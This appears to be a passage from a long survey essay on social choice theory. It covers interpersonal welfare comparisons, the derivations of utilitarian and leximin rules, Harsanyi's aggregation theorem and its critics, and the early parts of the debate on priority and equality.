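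| Levels and units | a + bWᵢ | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | Utilitarian sum |
| Ratios within each life, all welfare above zero | bᵢWᵢ | Strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity | Nash product with baseline 0 |
| Ratios between people, all welfare above zero | bWᵢ | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity, transfer | Sum of a power of welfare below 1, or the product |

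Sen also examined cases between these rows, in which we know people's exchange rates only to within a range.

### Unit comparisons and the sum

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived the utilitarian sum from unit comparisons by adapting an argument that the mathematician John Milnor had used for decisions under uncertainty. The proof for two people takes a few lines.

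Suppose option x gives Ann 5 and Bo 7, while option y gives Ann 9 and Bo 3. Both total 12. Since people's zeros are not comparable, we may subtract 5 from both of Ann's numbers and 3 from both of Bo's without changing how the options rank. That leaves (0, 4) for x and (4, 0) for y. These lists differ only in who has which number, so by anonymity x and y are equally good.

The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. If x gives (p, q), then y gives (p + d, q − d) for some d. Subtracting p from Ann's numbers and q − d from Bo's leaves (0, d) for x and (d, 0) for y, which tie. If x instead has the larger total, by an amount s, then taking s/2 from each person under x gives a reduced option with the same total as y, so the reduced option and y tie. Both people are better off under x than under the reduced option, so x is better than the reduced option by the Pareto condition, and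 therefore better than y. Options are thus ranked by the sum of Ann's and Bo's numbers.

The proof shifts Ann's and Bo's zeros separately but never changes the unit. Such shifts can reverse which of them is worse off, so a rule whose rankings must stay the same under these shifts cannot take account of who is worse off. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's indifference to the distribution of welfare comes with this invariance requirement. The theorem therefore has little force against prioritarians and egalitarians, who think that we can tell who is worse off and that this matters.

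Exchanging (0, 4) for (4, 0) is also questionable, because if we can compare only gains and losses, a 4 for Ann and a 4 for Bo are not the same level of welfare and can't be swapped as if they were. Nebel argues that the step has to rest on a different principle, that a gain of a given size counts equally whoever receives it. He proves that this principle and strong Pareto are enough to derive the sum, without using rescaling. The argument for utilitarianism then rests on a premise very close to its conclusion, rather than on limited information, as it first appeared to.

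Anonymity also makes every unit in the table count the same. Without it, Roberts reports, unit comparisons allow any weighted sum, so Bo's gains could count two or ten times as much as Ann's. But even with anonymity, the theorem doesn't determine whether the table has Bo's units right, and the advisers who disagreed about doubling Bo's numbers both satisfy every condition.

### Level comparisons and leximin

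Suppose we can say who is better off than whom but cannot compare gains. Consider two changes that each help a worse-off person and hurt a better-off one, while everyone else is unaffected. In the first, the worse-off person rises from 1 to 2 and the better-off person falls from 100 to 3. In the second, the worse-off person rises from 1 to 99 and the better-off person falls from 101 to 100. The four numbers stand in the same order in both changes, so a single increasing function turns one set into the other, and a rule that uses only comparisons of levels must treat the changes alike.

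The rule cannot treat both changes as neutral. If the first were neutral, it would still be neutral with a rise from 1 to 1.5 instead of 1 to 2, because the order is the same. The extra half unit would then make no difference, which violates strong Pareto. So the rule must favor either the worse-off person in every conflict of this kind or the better-off person in every one. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that anonymity and separability extend this choice to all other cases. This leaves leximin and leximax, and minimal equity rules out leximax.

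The economist Peter Hammond had reached leximin more directly in 1976. He assumed that the worse-off person wins such conflicts, a condition now known as Hammond equity. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that a slightly stronger version of his condition, together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, yields leximin with no assumption about comparability at all. That result depends almost entirely on the equity condition, which anyone who thinks that a vast loss to one person can outweigh a tiny gain to someone slightly worse off will reject. The argument from levels gives the worse-off the same extreme priority because it assumes that we can't tell vast losses from tiny ones, which is a better reason to look for more information than to adopt leximin.

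Roberts showed in 1980, with still fewer conditions, that if only welfare levels are comparable, the welfare of one person under each option determines the ranking, except in ties. Anonymity then requires us to choose that person by position, such as the worst off or the third from the bottom, and an equity condition makes it the worst off.

### Comparing both levels and units

D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that anyone could compare people's levels of welfare without also being able to compare their gains, or the reverse. They thought that if we allow comparisons between people at all, the only natural assumption is that we can make both kinds. Everyone's welfare is then measured on the same scale, and we may change only the scale's unit and zero.

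Even this excludes many rules. Roberts gives the example of a rule on which two people at 10 and 10 are as well off overall as two people at 8 and 14. Halving the distances from 10 turns the second pair into 9 and 12, and doubling them turns it into 6 and 18, so both of these pairs must also tie with 10 and 10. One such rule doubles the worse-off person's number and adds the better-off person's, which gives 30 every time. It gives extra weight to the worse off, but that weight cannot grow as inequality grows. The weight must also be the same whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, since adding a constant to all the numbers doesn't change the ranking.

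In a society of three or more people, that rule, which weights people by their rank, fails separability. Cy's welfare can affect whether Ann or Bo ranks second from the bottom, and so how much each of them counts, even when Cy is equally well off under both options. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that separability and continuity, with strong Pareto and anonymity, leave only the utilitarian sum, which ignores levels of welfare even though information about them is available. In the same year Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers found that, if we drop continuity and keep minimal equity, the rule must be leximin or must agree with the sum whenever the totals differ. Maskin therefore needs continuity to rule out leximin and separability to rule out rank weights.

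### Ratio scales, products and powers

If welfare has a natural zero and everyone is above it, we can say that Ann is twice as well off under one option as under another. If everyone has such a scale but people's units are unrelated, we may multiply each person's numbers by a different factor. Multiplying a number by a factor adds a constant to its logarithm, so the proof for the sum also applies to the logarithms of welfare. Ranking options by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking them by the product. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) use this shortcut to derive the Nash product in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

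The product needs no exchange rate, but they note that its scales still share a zero. That zero must also be fixed. Their 1977 paper shows that if everyone's zero could move together by an arbitrary amount, separate units would make the shared zero useless. Adding 1 to everybody's numbers and then doubling only Ann's moves her zero by 2 and Bo's by 1, and combinations of such steps can move the two zeros independently. The rule then can't compare anything between people, so it must be a dictatorship.

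With a common unit as well as a common zero, we may multiply everyone's numbers only by the same factor, so more rules keep the same ranking after rescaling. Separability and continuity, together with strong Pareto and anonymity, require the rule to put each person's welfare through some function g and add the results. Ties must also remain ties when all the numbers are multiplied by a common factor, such as 2. Suppose that g(W) is the logarithm of W + 1. Two people at 1 and 11 tie with two people at 3 and 5, since 2 × 12 and 4 × 6 are both 24. Doubling everything gives 3 × 23 = 69 against 7 × 11 = 77, so the ranking would depend on the unit. With square roots, 1 and 9 tie with 4 and 4, and 2 and 18 still tie with 8 and 8. Only powers and the logarithm preserve every tie, and the transfer condition excludes powers of 1 or more.

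These are the prioritarian rules in the family Moulin describes, and they work only if nobody's welfare is below zero. If welfare can be negative, Nebel reports, no continuous rule that gives priority to the worse off at every level keeps the same ranking when the unit changes. According to Blackorby and colleagues, the only power-form rules that never favour inequality are then those that add up welfare but give negative welfare more weight than positive welfare. If negative welfare counts double, moving a unit of welfare from someone at 10 to someone at −4 is an improvement, but moving it to someone at 4 makes no difference.

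### Where the comparable numbers come from

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond object that this framework assumes comparability without explaining it. The theorems start from a table and a list of permitted rescalings, and do not show how anyone could discover that Bo's unit equals Ann's. D'Aspremont and Gevers wrote in 1977 that they took such judgements "as given".

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers accept much of this. They write that an observer must choose comparable welfare numbers for everyone before applying any rule, and that other people may disagree with her choice. Suppose that two observers rank options by the sum of welfare, think that welfare depends only on income, and assume that everyone has the same utility function. One option gives two people incomes of 100 and 0, and another gives them 40 each. The observer who equates welfare with income prefers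 the first option, by 100 to 80. The observer who uses the square root of income prefers the second, by 12.6 to 10. According to the survey, both can be thoroughly rational, and the theory "can hardly help them solve their conflict".

That limit applies to the inputs, and the theorems still hold. They are most useful for finding out what a person who defends a rule has already assumed. For example, someone who maximises a total has to defend an exchange rate, and someone who maximises a product has to defend a baseline. According to the survey, the numbers also need not be utilities. An observer could enter an index of each person's opportunities, or life expectancy, for which a common scale is much easier to find, but she would then have to argue that this is what matters.

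### Nebel's reformulation without numbers

Nebel objects to the invariance requirement itself. In Sen's framework, doubling every number in a welfare table can mean either that the unit is smaller or that lives are better, an ambiguity that Morreau and Weymark pointed out. Nebel removes the ambiguity by applying his rules directly to levels of welfare instead of to numbers. He states what is comparable by describing how these levels relate, for instance that one is higher than another or that one gap is larger than another. Since there are no units to change, doubling everyone's welfare makes their lives better, and an invariance condition becomes a moral claim that such a change should never affect how options compare.

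Once it is a moral claim, we can reject it. Nebel gives the example of a rule that ranks options by how many people they put above a fixed level of welfare, with leximin to break ties. This rule is neither leximin nor leximax, yet it uses only judgements about who is above what level, just as a rock collector can accept only minerals above a certain hardness without knowing how much harder one mineral is than another. A similar rule with a separate threshold for each person avoids Arrow's conclusion without making any comparisons between people.

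Nebel also describes a way to add up welfare without interpersonal comparisons. The rule divides each person's gain or loss by a yardstick, which is a fixed interval in her own welfare, and adds the results. Halving Bo's yardstick makes his gains count double. Two people could therefore agree that there is no fact about whether Bo feels things more strongly than Ann, and still disagree about how much his gains should count.

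The same move also allows prioritarian rules that apply to negative welfare. One such rule sets an amount of welfare λ, assigns each person a penalty of e^(−W/λ), and ranks the option with the smaller total penalty higher. Suppose λ is 4 on some scale. If two people are both at 4, their total penalty is 0.736, slightly less than the 0.742 for two people at 2 and 8. If everyone's welfare then halves while λ stays at 4, the total is 1.213 for the equal option and 1.147 for the unequal one, now at 1 and 4, so the rule ranks the unequal option higher. This reversal disqualifies the rule in Sen's framework, but in Nebel's it is an acceptable response to everyone becoming worse off.

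The best case for invariance, as Nebel presents it, is that if we learn how well off people are only by comparing them with each other, we cannot tell a world in which everybody is twice as well off from one in which nobody is. A rule that treats these worlds differently may therefore give rankings that no one could know to be right. Nebel replies that moral truths need not be knowable, and that many comparisons will be the same in either world. He adds that we might draw conclusions about the threshold from confident judgements about which option is better. He grants that special levels make a theory less simple, and that a rule with a special number for every level of every life would be as pointless as adding objects' masses in grams to their heights in inches.

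This shows that poor information about welfare gives a decision-maker less help but does not by itself force anyone to accept dictatorship or leximin. In the case of Ann, Bo and Cy, a threshold of 5 favours option B, which puts two people above it, while a threshold of 9 favours option A, which puts one above it. People who could not agree on Bo's unit may find it just as hard to agree on a threshold or a yardstick, and no measurement of Bo would help them choose.

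### Whether welfare adds up

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that comparable units do not justify speaking of a population's total welfare as if it were like the total mass of milk in a row of bottles, as utilitarians often do. Two rooms that are each at 2 degrees Celsius do not have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. The number 4 represents the sum of the differences between each room's temperature and the freezing point of water. Similarly, if welfare is measured on a scale with comparable units but no natural zero, we can add Ann's loss to Bo's gain but not Ann's level of welfare to Bo's.

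As long as the same people exist under every option, this makes no practical difference, because utilitarianism ranks any two options only by the sum of people's gains and losses in moving from one to the other.

The choice of zero point matters when the options contain different numbers of people. Suppose we add a fourth person with a welfare of 2 to option A. The total rises from 18 to 20, so the addition looks like an improvement. If we first subtract 3 from everyone's numbers, option A totals 9 and the fourth person is at −1, so adding her lowers the total to 8 and looks like a loss. To tell whether adding her is an improvement, we need to know which level of welfare is really zero.

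Some philosophers propose choosing a level of welfare and calling it zero. Candidates include a life that never gets better or worse, a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse, and the value of never existing. Nebel replies that calling a level zero does not make it zero welfare, just as labelling water's freezing point 0°C does not mean that freezing water has no temperature. The candidates may also correspond to different levels, and each rests on disputed assumptions.

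A physical operation defines both zero length and the sum of two lengths. Laying two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, and we can define "twice as long" as the length of two copies laid end to end. Nebel looks for a similar way of combining lives. One option is to imagine a person who leads two lives in succession, and to define the sum of their levels of welfare as the value of the pair to her. But enough copies of a short rod will exceed any longer rod, and lives would have to behave in the same way. A long enough series of barely good lives would then be better for a person than a single superb one, which many people would deny. Nebel finds that the other operations he considers require similarly controversial assumptions, and he leaves open whether welfare can be summed at all.

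## 1953 to 2026: Harsanyi's arguments from choice under risk

Arrow and Sen studied options whose consequences everyone knows, whereas the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi studied gambles. In papers of 1953 and 1955, he used a new theory of rational choice under risk to argue for the utilitarian sum. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe him as going against the trend of the time. His argument addressed a gap in earlier utilitarian work. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that we should add welfare up.

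### Measuring utility with gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility scale from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose Bo would most like a week in the mountains and least like a week at home. We set home at 0 and the mountains at 1. If he is indifferent between a week in the city and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the mountains and a 30 per cent chance of home, the city has a utility of 0.7.

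Now offer him a coin toss between the city and the seaside, which has a utility of 0.3. We can replace each prize with the gamble that Bo finds equally good. He then has a chance of ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5 of ending up in the mountains, so the toss has a utility of 0.5. In general, a gamble's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ.

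This average is the gamble's expected utility. Expected utility represents a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy four axioms. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the ranking must have no cycles. Continuity requires that when three gambles are ranked best, middle and worst, some mixtures of the best and the worst are better than the middle one and others are worse. Independence requires that if one gamble is better than another, adding the same chance of a third gamble to both does not change which is better.

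Choosing different end points would change only the scale's unit and zero, so the scale is cardinal. Robbins could have accepted such numbers, but nothing in Bo's choices links his scale to Ann's.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's argument of 1953 starts from the idea that a moral judgement about a society is an impersonal one. He took this to mean a judgement that someone would make in complete ignorance of her own position, which he modelled as an equal chance of landing in each. A rational person in that situation would choose the society with the highest expected utility:

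(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Bo or Cy would get 10, 4 or 4 under option A, an average of 6, and an average of 5.67 under option B. She chooses A because its average is higher. A also has the higher utilitarian sum, since dividing both totals by three does not change their order.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds the same idea in a 1945 paper by the economist William Vickrey. Vickrey's observer does not know what income she will have but keeps her own tastes, so two observers with different attitudes to risk can rank the same societies differently. In 1955 Harsanyi specified that the observer must also imagine having the tastes of the person whose place she might occupy. She then needs preferences between, say, being Ann in the mountains and being Bo in the city, which philosophers call extended preferences. Harsanyi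 required these preferences to agree with Ann's own whenever both alternatives involve being Ann.

Mongin questions the step from ignorance to equal chances, which relies on an old and much disputed principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher John Rawls also used ignorance of one's position, but without probabilities. Harsanyi compared Ann with Bo through the extended preferences, relying on psychology. He thought that observers who knew what causes people's tastes, and the laws connecting those causes with satisfaction, would all rank the possible lives the same way.

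Mongin replies with the example of a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker. Both may understand perfectly what each life is like, and each may still prefer the other's life. Knowing the causes of a preference does not oblige anyone to share it. If observers' extended preferences differ, each arrives at her own utilitarian formula, so two impartial observers can disagree about whether to choose A or B.

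### When people rank lives differently

*Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) asks whether conflicting extended preferences could be combined into one ranking of lives. The question matters to anyone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Queen Victoria was surely better off than an average Roman slave, but their preferences about their own lives don't compare the two. If everyone's extended preferences rank her life above his, that could be what makes her better off.

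Matthew Adler proposed counting one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's rational extended preferences agree that it is. A single well-informed person who thinks education makes a life worse could then prevent us from saying an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a country of any size, somebody will disagree with the others about almost every pair of lives, so we could compare almost none of them. Greaves and Lederman call a rule spineless if it gives every person such a veto over every pair.

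They prove that the problem extends well beyond Adler's rule. They drop Arrow's demand for a complete ranking, require the rule to work only for a reasonably diverse range of preferences, and require transitivity only when one life is strictly better than another. Even under these weaker conditions, any rule that respects unanimity, treats people alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is spineless over that range. Using people's preferences about gambles between lives does not help, because Sen had already shown that cardinal numbers without a common scale make no difference when independence holds.

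Greaves and Lederman recommend that defenders of extended preferences give up the condition, so that people's attitudes to other lives can influence how two lives compare. Greaves and Lederman themselves think that other difficulties defeat the approach.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 does not require anyone to imagine being somebody else. It has three conditions.

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
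- The planner's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. This is Pareto indifference, extended to gambles.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

These conditions allow some weights to be zero or negative. But all the weights are positive if the planner must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*).

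The case of two people, Ann and Bo, shows why the sum appears. We choose one option as a baseline and set Ann's, Bo's and the planner's utilities to 0 there. By Pareto indifference, the planner's utility depends only on Ann's and Bo's, so we can write it as V(p, q) when Ann has p and Bo has q. We now compare two tosses of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann p, Bo q | Ann 0, Bo 0 |
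| Second toss | Ann p, Bo 0 | Ann 0, Bo q |

Ann's expected utility is p/2 and Bo's is q/2 in both. Ann and Bo are therefore indifferent, so the planner is too. Since the planner also uses expected utility, ½V(p, q) = ½V(p, 0) + ½V(0, q), and therefore V(p, q) = V(p, 0) + V(0, q).

Each part is proportional to the person's utility. A 30 per cent chance of (p, 0), with the baseline otherwise, gives Ann an expected utility of 0.3p and Bo an expected utility of 0, so V(0.3p, 0) = 0.3V(p, 0). The same holds for any probability, so V(p, 0) is a fixed multiple of p. By the same reasoning, V(0, q) is a fixed multiple of q. The planner therefore maximises a₁p + a₂q.

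This proof assumes that we can give Ann p while leaving Bo at the baseline, and vice versa. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi relied on such an assumption without stating it. Other proofs don't need it, though more than one set of weights may then fit the planner's ranking.

Someone who values equality may deny that the two tosses are equally good. If p and q are equal, Ann and Bo fare alike however the first toss lands, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that believing equality is intrinsically valuable is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. The condition is also less compelling if people assign different probabilities to the same events. Ann and Bo may both welcome a bet on a race because each is sure of winning, and a planner who knows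 that one of them is wrong need not defer to their agreement.

### The weights

The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose the table for Ann, Bo and Cy contains utilities derived from gambles, and a planner gives everyone a weight of 1. We could equally well represent Bo's preferences with 8 and 12 instead of 4 and 6. If we also halve his weight, the totals are unchanged:

A: 10 + ½ × 8 + 4 = 18

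B: 4 + ½ × 12 + 7 = 17

The same is true of every other option and every gamble, so we cannot tell from the planner's choices whether she counts Bo's units in full or thinks he feels everything twice as strongly and gives him half the weight. A second planner, who gives Bo's original units a weight of 2, chooses B and also satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem therefore does not settle the two advisers' dispute about Bo's exchange rate.

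Sen added that the theorem covers only one set of preferences at a time, so Bo's weight might change whenever somebody's tastes did. In 1994 Mongin answered this with a version that covers every possible table of utilities. If independence of irrelevant alternatives is also required, the weights must be the same for all tables. But if Bo's weight is fixed, doubling his numbers can change the ranking, so the planner needs a reason to use one scale for Bo over another. One proposal is to normalise each person's scale using that person's own preferences.

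Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fix the weights with level comparisons instead. Their principle of impartiality is the anonymity condition applied to levels of welfare. Suppose Ann and Bo could each be at the same low level or the same high level. Raising Ann from low to high while Bo stays low must then be as good as raising Bo while Ann stays low. Their gains therefore count equally, which gives us an exchange rate between their units of welfare even though we compared only levels. Similarly, we can calibrate two unmarked thermometers by dipping both in freezing and then in boiling water.

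This works only if people have the same attitude to risk. Suppose the middle level is as good for Ann as a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the high level and otherwise the low one, while Bo would need a 70 per cent chance. If we set the low level at 0 and the high level at 1 for both, the middle level has a utility of 0.5 for Ann and 0.7 for Bo. Impartiality requires that raising only Ann from low to high be as good as raising only Bo from low to high, so their utilities must have equal weight. But it also requires that raising only Ann from low to middle be as good as raising only Bo from low to middle, and with equal weights 0.5 would have to equal 0.7. We must give up impartiality, the Pareto condition or expected utility, or deny that Ann's and Bo's own attitudes to risk determine which gambles are good for them.

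### Whether the theorem needs interpersonal comparisons

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome argued in 1987 that it assumes them, and Richard Jeffrey argued in 1971 that we can derive them from a social ranking we judge to be fair. Harsanyi himself held that a rational and impartial person must act as if she made such comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively.

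Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, defends Harsanyi by treating the weights as dimensional constants rather than pure numbers. Prices are an everyday example. If flour costs £2 a kilogram and cloth costs £5 a metre, 3 kilograms of flour and 2 metres of cloth cost £16. We can calculate this total without comparing kilograms with metres. Ann's and Bo's weights likewise convert each person's welfare into overall good. Measuring the flour in grams changes its price to £0.002 a gram and leaves the bill at £16, just as doubling Bo's numbers and halving his weight leaves the planner's total at 18.

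This shows that weighted utilitarianism makes sense without interpersonal comparisons, but it also makes equal weights harder to define. A price of 2 per kilogram and one of 2 per metre are not equal in any useful sense, because switching from kilograms to grams changes the first number but not the second. Without comparisons, a planner can therefore give Ann and Bo weights but cannot claim to be treating them equally. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) argues that the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare is not strictly true, but that a suitably revised version of it is. Nebel's planner, for example, must still decide how much of Bo's gain would make up for Ann's loss.

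### Whether attitudes to risk measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem concerns sums of utilities that represent preferences about gambles, while utilitarians want to add up welfare, and the two may differ. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. The planner will then prefer giving two people 5 units of welfare each to giving one of them 10 and the other 0, since the square roots total 4.47 rather than 3.16. Adding the square roots of welfare is the prioritarian rule from the original example, and it satisfies every condition of the theorem.

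The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress. With square roots of welfare, 5 units for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing, and she would need about a 71 per cent chance of the 10 to accept the gamble. A planner who prefers an even distribution of welfare must also think that caution about welfare is good for each individual. If the planner ignores distribution, he must think that a gamble is as good for a person as getting its average welfare for certain. Broome calls this view Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, because it implies that staking all one's welfare on an even chance of doubling it or losing it is as good as keeping it.

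Sen wrote in 1976 that nobody has to use only utilities from gambles when talking about welfare, and that his own welfare numbers reflected introspection about people's welfare levels and the gaps between them. Harsanyi never really answered the objection. He wrote in 1977 that Sen wanted to maximise a sum of utilities from gambles while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

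Greaves thinks the two were arguing about the meaning of a word. She suggests that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it means for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another. Similarly, a box "twice the size" of another may have twice the volume or edges twice as long. Methods for measuring welfare without gambles also depend on assumptions. For example, we could ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its years. If the word had no settled meaning, Harsanyi was free to use gambles to give it a precise one, and his conclusion then counts as utilitarian.

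This is a good defence of Harsanyi's terminology, but it does not change the planner's rankings. If people are as cautious about gambles as the square roots imply, she will prefer 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 on Sen's scale, whether we call her a utilitarian or a prioritarian. The important question is how much caution is good for people, and the theorem takes the answer as an input.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) offer a stronger reply on Harsanyi's behalf. Suppose someone already ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, on whatever scale she likes. If she also accepts expected utility and the Pareto condition, her ranking of those outcomes must match a weighted sum of the utilities that represent people's preferences over gambles. Utilities equal to the square root of welfare cannot produce this match, because they break the tie between an outcome where two people have 5 each and one where they have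 10 and 0. When people's preferences are diverse enough, only utilities that rise in proportion to welfare will fit. So a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions cannot keep a separate scale of welfare that ignores risk. The argument does not apply to prioritarians, because they do not rank the two outcomes as equal in the first place.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the planner's independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bo both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and it would raise either person's utility from 0 to 1. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bo. Independence then implies that a coin toss between the two is as good as giving the dose to Ann outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bo a fair chance.

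Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", that is, from the axioms of expected utility. One argument on his side is that a planner who prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Ann the dose should also want to toss again after the coin comes down for Ann, because she faces the same choice as before. Diamond's defenders can reply that Bo has already had his chance, and that a fair planner should take this into account.

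One way to develop that reply is to include fairness in the description of the outcomes. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets the dose because the planner chose her", and preferring the toss no longer violates independence. If fair treatment is good for Ann and Bo, it belongs in their utilities and the weighted sum still holds. But if a toss is fairer without being better for anyone, preferring it conflicts with Pareto indifference. Anyone who prefers the toss in Diamond's example must therefore either say that unfairness harms Bo even when he loses nothing else, or allow something other than people's interests to count.

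### Identifying the weights

If Diamond is right about the toss, the planner's choices may reveal more than Harsanyi's theorem allows. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* keeps expected utility for each individual but requires the planner to obey independence only where there are no trade-offs between people. One of the resulting rules gives half the weight to the worst-off person's expected utility and half to the average expected utility. Giving Ann the dose scores ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25. The toss gives both people an expected utility of ½ and scores 0.5, so a planner using this rule prefers the toss, as Diamond does.

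For two people, the rule adds ¾ of the worse-off person's utility to ¼ of the better-off person's. One of Bo's units counts as much as three of Ann's while he is worse off than she is, and a third as much as one of hers once he is better off. An observer who does not know the right scales would still see the rate at which the planner trades Bo's units for Ann's fall to a ninth of its former value at some point, and could infer that the planner regards the two as equally well off there. From a second such point, at a higher level of welfare, the observer can also tell which gain for Bo the planner considers equal to which gain for Ann. Doubling Bo's utility numbers would put these points in the wrong places, and no change in his weight could correct that.

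Mononen proves that the weights and a common scale are identifiable within a broad family of such rules if every redistribution between people makes a difference in some situation. The utilitarian sum is the exception, because its exchange rate never changes. But the identified scale only tells us how the planner compares Ann with Bo. If two planners disagree about how strongly Bo feels, each will reveal their own scale, and we cannot tell from their choices which of them is right.

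### Conditions that hold only approximately

People are often undecided between gambles. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The person counts one gamble as at least as good as another only if all the functions agree. Earlier work had shown that, under the usual Pareto condition, every utility function a planner uses must be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. But the planner could still ignore most of the possible combinations. Kurata and Nakamura add that if nobody finds one gamble at least as good as another, the planner should not do so either. As long as everyone firmly prefers some outcome to some other, the planner must then include a weighted sum for every combination, and so cannot resolve people's doubts for them by dropping some of their utility functions.

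In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) considers a planner who may violate the Pareto condition slightly. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, she may still prefer y, but by at most ε on her own utility scale. Nascimento proves that her utility function then differs by at most ε/2 from some weighted sum of people's utilities with no negative weights.

Suppose option x is best for Ann and worst for Bo, while y and z are both worst for Ann and best for Bo. The only difference between y and z is that a promise is kept in z but not in y, and neither Ann nor Bo cares whether it is kept. The planner gives x, y and z utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, so she violates Pareto indifference by 0.1. If Bo's utilities are 0, 1 and 1, then weighting his by 0.95 and Ann's by 0 gives sums of 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of the planner's utilities.

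A planner with minor concerns besides welfare will therefore behave much like a weighted utilitarian. Nascimento shows that this result holds equally well if we rescale anyone's utility and adjust that person's weight to match, so it does not narrow the choice of weights.

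## 1971 to 2026: giving priority to the worse off, and valuing equality

Harsanyi's planner maximises a weighted sum, so she will let the worst off become even worse off whenever others gain enough. The American philosopher John Rawls rejected this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and he also gave up measuring welfare. Under his difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The principle applies only after everyone has equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

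### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, which he presumes every rational person wants, whatever else she wants. These goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Suppose one tax system leaves the poorest group with £14,000 a year and the richest with £90,000, while another leaves them with £15,000 and £60,000. If nothing else differs, the difference principle favours the second, and applying it doesn't require knowing how much a pound matters to either group. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson think that leximin, which they describe as inspired by this principle, gives the worst off too much priority.

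In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Amartya Sen objected that people convert goods into welfare at different rates. If two people each have £1,500 a month and one spends £500 on adapted transport because she uses a wheelchair, they are still equally well off on an index of income. Sen thought Rawls had mistaken the goods for the advantage people get from them. He proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as moving about or being well nourished.

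Rawls held that citizens are responsible for fitting their wants to the resources they can expect, so Bo's need for caviar gives him no claim to a larger income. This is reasonable for tastes people can change, but it handles disability poorly. To compensate for disability, we have to judge how much extra income makes up for a given loss of mobility, and then weigh mobility against nourishment. We have better evidence for these comparisons than for comparisons of pleasure, but they bring back the exchange rates that primary goods were meant to avoid.

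### Nozick's utility monster

Robert Nozick raised a different objection to maximising total utility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more utility from whatever other people give up than they lose. To maximise the total, people would have to give it everything they have, including their lives. Edgeworth also gave larger shares to people who got more pleasure from them, but only until the gain from giving them more fell below someone else's, which never happens with the monster.

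A utilitarian can reply that no human being is like the monster. This defends most policies a utilitarian would recommend, but the objection still applies to the principle itself. Some philosophers now ask whether artificial minds could have welfare on that scale. The example also depends on comparing units of welfare between individuals. Anyone who denies that one individual's gain can be larger than another's loss cannot describe the monster, and so cannot use it as an objection to summing welfare.

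### Priority and equality

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The healthy child would flourish in a suburb, and the other could get special treatment in a city. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture given in 1991, put figures on the choice:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

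The sum is higher for the suburb, 34 to 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and he called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit argued that two quite different views could support that decision.

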